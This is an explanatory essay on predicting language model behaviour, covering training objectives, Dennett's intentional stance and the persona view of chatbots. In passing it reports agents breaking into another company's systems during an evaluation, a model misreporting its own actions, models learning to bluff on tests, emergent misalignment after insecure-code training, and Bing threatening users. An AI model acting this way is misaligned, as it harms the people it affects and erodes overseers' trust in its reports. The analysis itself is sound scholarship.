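We can tell from a training objective which way training pushes a network, but not how far the network will get. McCoy and colleagues predict that a model will decode messages more accurately when the sentences are more probable. On the least probable sentences, GPT-4 decoded 13 per cent of messages and o1 decoded 47 per cent, and both results agree with that prediction. A score of 99 per cent would also agree with it, as long as the model did better still on probable sentences. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they predict which tasks are harder for a model, not which tasks it can't do.

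Reinforcement learning can weaken these tendencies without removing them, because a reply's starting probability remains a factor in its new one under the reweighting formula. The imperfect decoder gave "code" odds of 0.18 against "come". If developers reward the correct word with one point and set β to 0.2, training multiplies those odds by exp(5), or about 148, and the decoder is right 96 per cent of the time. But if "come" had been 50,000 times as likely as "code" instead of 500 times, the same reward would make the decoder right only 21 per cent of the time. A model trained this way would do very well on most sentences and still fail on strange ones, which is roughly what happened with o1.

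Unlike teacher forcing, reinforcement learning on whole replies also gives a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes. A reply that corrects an early mistake can still earn the full reward.

Written reasoning can remove some errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters, so the training objective alone doesn't explain this error.

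Later training also introduces its own tendencies. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards they matched less well, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Optimising a model for ordinary test scores should also teach it to bluff, a prediction that follows from how the tests are graded rather than from next-token prediction.

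## Describing a model as an agent with beliefs and goals

People often describe models as having beliefs and goals. A programmer may say that Claude thinks a file is missing, or that an agent is trying to get a program to run. Saying that a model bluffs on a test likewise implies that it thinks it may be wrong and wants the marks anyway. Such descriptions don't mention tokens, weights or internal activity, and they would apply equally well to a person.

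### The intentional stance

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) defended describing things as having beliefs and goals on the grounds that such descriptions make predictions possible. In what he calls the intentional stance, an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer could instead predict from the thing's physical make-up (the physical stance) or its design (the design stance). Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves by following its transistors or reading its code, but it is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules.

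To explain when such a description picks out something real, Dennett uses a picture made of 900 dots. It shows five black bars with white gaps between them, but some dots have flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender could also state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions:

length of message = bits for the rule + bits for the exceptions

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list. The description may have exceptions, but each one adds to its length. For 900 dots, an ideal code takes about 73 bits to record the exceptions if 1 per cent of the dots have flipped, and about 730 if a quarter have. If half have flipped, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so stating the rule as well makes the description longer than the list.

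Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. Anyone could use the rule to predict every cell perfectly, but they would have to work through trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognises the chess player can guess its next move in her head. This guess is risky. Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave about three in a position with 30.

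A language model's multiplications determine the probability of every token, but nobody could work through them by hand to find out what a programming agent will do next. If we describe the agent as trying to find the bug, we can expect it to read the error message. The description "it predicts the next token" is just as short, but it is consistent with anything the agent might do, because all its actions start with tokens.

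Dennett's standard for belief is less strict than the tests by intervention. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. For Dennett, a regularity in behaviour is enough, even if it results from many small causes that look nothing like a belief. The regularity must still support successful predictions. He points out that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

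### An agent or a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply talk of beliefs and goals to a character that the network plays. In their view, the network itself has no beliefs or goals. If a prompt describes a helpful assistant, the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would write. They compare the network to an improvising actor who has not settled on a role in advance. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new reply rules some out.

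Within a single conversation, this view and the plain intentional stance often lead to the same predictions. They differ about what happens when someone repeats part of the conversation. Suppose a chatbot playing Twenty Questions is supposed to be thinking of an object. The user gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates it. A player who had chosen an object would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues expect the chatbot sometimes to name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A standard model can make a random choice only by writing it down. If a reasoning model had written "teapot" in its hidden notes, both views would predict that it would answer "teapot" each time.

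Shanahan and colleagues also use repeated answers to distinguish three kinds of falsehood:

- If the model is making something up, its answers should vary widely. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday fit this description.
- If it plays an honest character but has outdated information, it should keep giving the same wrong answer. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might always name France as champions.
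- If it plays a deceiver, its answers may be stable in one conversation but change with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age only to a buyer who didn't know it.

The test needs some care, since a low temperature would also make an invented answer come out the same way every time.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and left open how much reinforcement learning changes their account. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all at Anthropic, extend the account to finished chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant".

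The most interesting evidence from Marks and colleagues is about how training on one narrow task affects other behaviour. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of person would give each reply. Someone who adds security flaws without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request may just be trying to help. If we assumed that the model had a fixed set of goals, we would have no reason to expect training on insecure code to affect unrelated conversations.

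The character view also helps explain some strange remarks. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. A character modelled on human shopkeepers might promise this, but a rational agent with accurate beliefs about itself would not.

Another experiment fits the character view less well. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful task, which it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model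 usually gave the two results about equal probability.

If the preference belonged only to the Assistant, it should not have affected a coin that someone else was tossing. The network may have acquired a preference of its own, or post-training may have changed its predictions about the whole conversation instead of just the Assistant's part. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. One of their results counts against a strong version of the first view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. Anthropic is confident that the character view explains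 an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how complete the explanation is.

### Is a very smart, very motivated person the best guide?

Piper wrote in The Argument that, for almost all tasks that can be done on a computer, the best way to predict Claude's behaviour is to expect what a very smart, very motivated person would do. This case for the intentional stance is a claim about prediction, so Dennett's standard suits it well.

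Some evidence supports describing models by their aims. In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation. It explained their conduct mainly by what they seemed to be trying to find out. A complete record of the agents' tokens would be very long, while a description of their aim summarises much of it in a sentence and suggests what they would have done next. But METR identified the aim afterwards, and a successful prediction beforehand would be stronger evidence. The case also gives less support to Piper's version, because most smart, motivated people taking a test would not break into another company to learn more about the test.

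Piper's commenters gave counterexamples. One wrote that Claude Code couldn't really operate software with windows and buttons, and needed extensive documentation and hand-holding to use programs outside its training data. These are performance problems and count against her view, at least for the version he used in early 2026. He also asked whether she would give it a credit card and let it book a trip, but that is a question of trust, and many people wouldn't give their card to a brilliant stranger either. He took Anthropic's more than 100 engineering vacancies as a sign of Claude's limitations, but a company full of smart, motivated people also hires more of them.

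Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, as Piper would have predicted, but the original authors rejected both results. This early evidence, from only two cases, suggests that describing the agents as "smart and motivated" predicts their engineering better than their scientific judgement, although a clever newcomer to the field might fail in the same way.

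The weakest part of Piper's claim is the assertion that no other method predicts better. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the same data. Jones uses a simple rule and budgets for frequent errors. Brown has found a pattern in some of those errors, so he loses fewer bets but has to work harder. Both can get rich, and which rule is better depends on how much extra work Brown's takes and how much money the errors lose.

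Suppose a model succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100. Ten of the tasks involve counting letters, and it fails eight of those. Someone who always expects success is right 90 times. Someone who makes one exception, for counting letters, is right 96 times. Knowing the training objective lets us add another exception, that a model does worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. o1 showed this weakness when decoding a cipher, but a motivated person working letter by letter would not. Piper's description is therefore a good first guess that a little knowledge of how models are trained can improve.

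### Does an uneven record refute an ability?

Many critics treat strange failures as more than exceptions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues set out the argument as follows:

1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

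They compare this to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably suspect the student had cheated or memorised the answers. This reasoning is sound when no other explanation of the failure is as good. But linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. People who can add still make mistakes when they are tired or distracted.

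Some models' failure to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" may be similarly excusable, because they receive words in chunks rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues regard the failure as closer to a problem of perception than of thought.

A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with that ability would be less likely to fail in the same way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system that can count would fail the "strawberry" question with probability 0.6 because its input is split into tokens rather than letters, and one that cannot count would fail with probability 0.9. A failure then multiplies the odds against the ability by 1.5. Now suppose that changing the names in a logic puzzle would make a system that can reason fail with probability 0.05, and one that cannot reason fail with probability 0.6. This failure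 multiplies the odds against the ability by 12.

The surgeon riddle is a harder case for defenders of the models. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the story was changed so that the mother died, or when it stressed that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare this to a human error. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. In both cases, a familiar question may trigger a learned answer too quickly. The comparison is limited, since they acknowledge that people may be less easily fooled by the altered riddle.

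Beckmann and Queloz argue that shallow shortcuts and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same model. If so, a wrong answer to the altered riddle suggests that the model used a shortcut on that riddle, but it may handle others differently. A right answer to the original riddle would also be very weak evidence about whether the model reasons.

### How many excuses a description can use

With enough excuses for its failures, anyone could defend the claim that a model has a given ability. Dennett gives a comic example of a defence taken too far. To maintain that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded, someone suggests that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then has to explain why she would think that. Each excuse makes the description longer, and if every failure needs its own, the description is no shorter than a list of the failures.

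A good excuse covers many failures and predicts new results. The excuse that models read tokens rather than letters predicts that a model will count better if it first writes the letters out separately, as DeepSeek's R1 did with "DEEPSEEK". It doesn't explain why GPT-4 counted 30 letters in a list much more accurately than 29. That requires a second excuse, that models prefer probable answers, which also covers many errors with ciphers and sorting. With both excuses the description is still short, but it has changed from "it can count" to "it can count reliably when the letters are separate and the answer is a common one".

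Marks and colleagues also attribute some of the Assistant's errors to the network's lack of knowledge. They compare the Assistant to a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. Similarly, the network may be trying to portray a knowledgeable person but lack the knowledge to do so. This explanation is reasonable for miscounted letters but less helpful for Claude Haiku 4.5's reply to "Is 3 + 5 = 8?". The model worked out that the answer was yes, replied no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two inconsistent pictures of the Assistant, including one in which it answers no to simple questions about sums because they may be trick questions. But they also report a strong bias towards "no" on such questions, which predicts the same error without assuming a character.

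Whether a model has beliefs also depends on how belief is defined. Some theories treat the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts a belief as part of believing. Under such a theory, a model that calmly accepts every correction might have no beliefs. A chess computer would have beliefs under a very loose theory. Critics and defenders therefore need to agree on a definition before a test, or each side can adjust it to suit the result.

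### Modest ascription of beliefs

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism, the view that people may provisionally ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to a chatbot but should stop if good evidence counts against it. They start from the fact that people already talk about chatbots this way. This is weak evidence, because people also credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, with understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that closer inspection of ELIZA overturns that first impression.

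Their better argument is that belief may not require much. On one theory, which they take from Fodor, believing that Austin is the capital of Texas means having an internal state that represents this fact and plays the usual role of a belief, such as combining with desires to produce actions. Such a state can exist without feelings or self-awareness. They argue that even if human belief involves more, this simpler state is still a real kind of mental state, so calling it a belief is more than a convenient label.

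Fodor's standard requires a model to have the right internal state, in addition to behaving as the attributed beliefs predict. The experiment that replaced Texas with California found a state that carries information about a place and affects the answer. This is part of what the theory requires, but the experiment didn't show that the state combines with anything like a desire. Observers can therefore disagree about the same model. One following Dennett may say that an agent believes a file is missing as soon as this predicts what it does, while one following Fodor would want to examine its internal states first.

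On Dennett's view, some questions about what a model wants may have no answer. One user might describe a chatbot as wanting to be helpful, and another might describe it as wanting approval. If both descriptions predict its behavior equally well over time but sometimes fail in different cases, Dennett thinks there need not be a deeper fact about which is correct. Someone who follows Fodor would disagree and expect the chatbot's internal states to determine which is correct.

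Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues set a much higher bar for consciousness. They note that many theorists think subjective experience requires a highly integrated system, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness, which are hard to establish even in clever animals. They also set a higher bar for moral agency. Someone can therefore say that a chatbot believes Paris is in France without committing to the view that it can suffer or deserve blame.

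### Danger, trust and blame

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber observed that calling models just token predictors makes both danger and blame hard to see. That description does not imply that either is absent.

A model's tokens can do harm once another program or a person acts on them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an agent with access to email or a bank account can cause real losses even if it is only playing a role, which would be little comfort to someone it had tricked into sending money. The agents in METR's report attacked real systems. Whether a model could threaten humanity is a much larger question. The fact that a model outputs tokens doesn't settle it, because the answer depends on the model's abilities, its access to tools and the safeguards around it.

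On the character view, one danger is that a model could act out a story about machines that turn on people. Such stories, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, are part of the training text. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the first part of a sentence about a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. The reply is poor evidence of a hidden plan, but an agent with the right tools could do damage by acting out such a story, whether or not it wanted anything.

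The token description gives a reason to expect biased output, since pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including their prejudices. A token predictor may not be the kind of thing that can deserve moral blame, but developers choose the training text and test the result, and a company that uses a model to sort job applications chooses to rely on it. Neither can excuse a biased decision by saying that the model only predicts tokens.

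Describing a model as an agent encourages different mistakes. People's abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, so we normally expect someone who can prove a difficult theorem to be able to count the letters in a word. A model's success at one task is much weaker evidence that it can do another, so users have reason to check each kind of task separately. We also expect people to know basic facts about themselves, but the answers from OpenAI's o3 sometimes included the false claim that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. A model's account of how it reached an answer therefore needs checking too.

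Users may also expect loyalty or affection. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others that it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues explain such replies as the chatbot playing familiar roles that the conversation had drawn out, and warn that a vulnerable user who took the replies literally could be manipulated. A promise from a character the model plays is also less reliable than a person's, because the character may change during the conversation.

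Agent language can also put responsibility in the wrong place. "The agent decided to delete the files" may be a good explanation of what happened, and may even help predict what the agent would do again, but it leaves out who gave the agent permission to delete files and who was supposed to supervise it.
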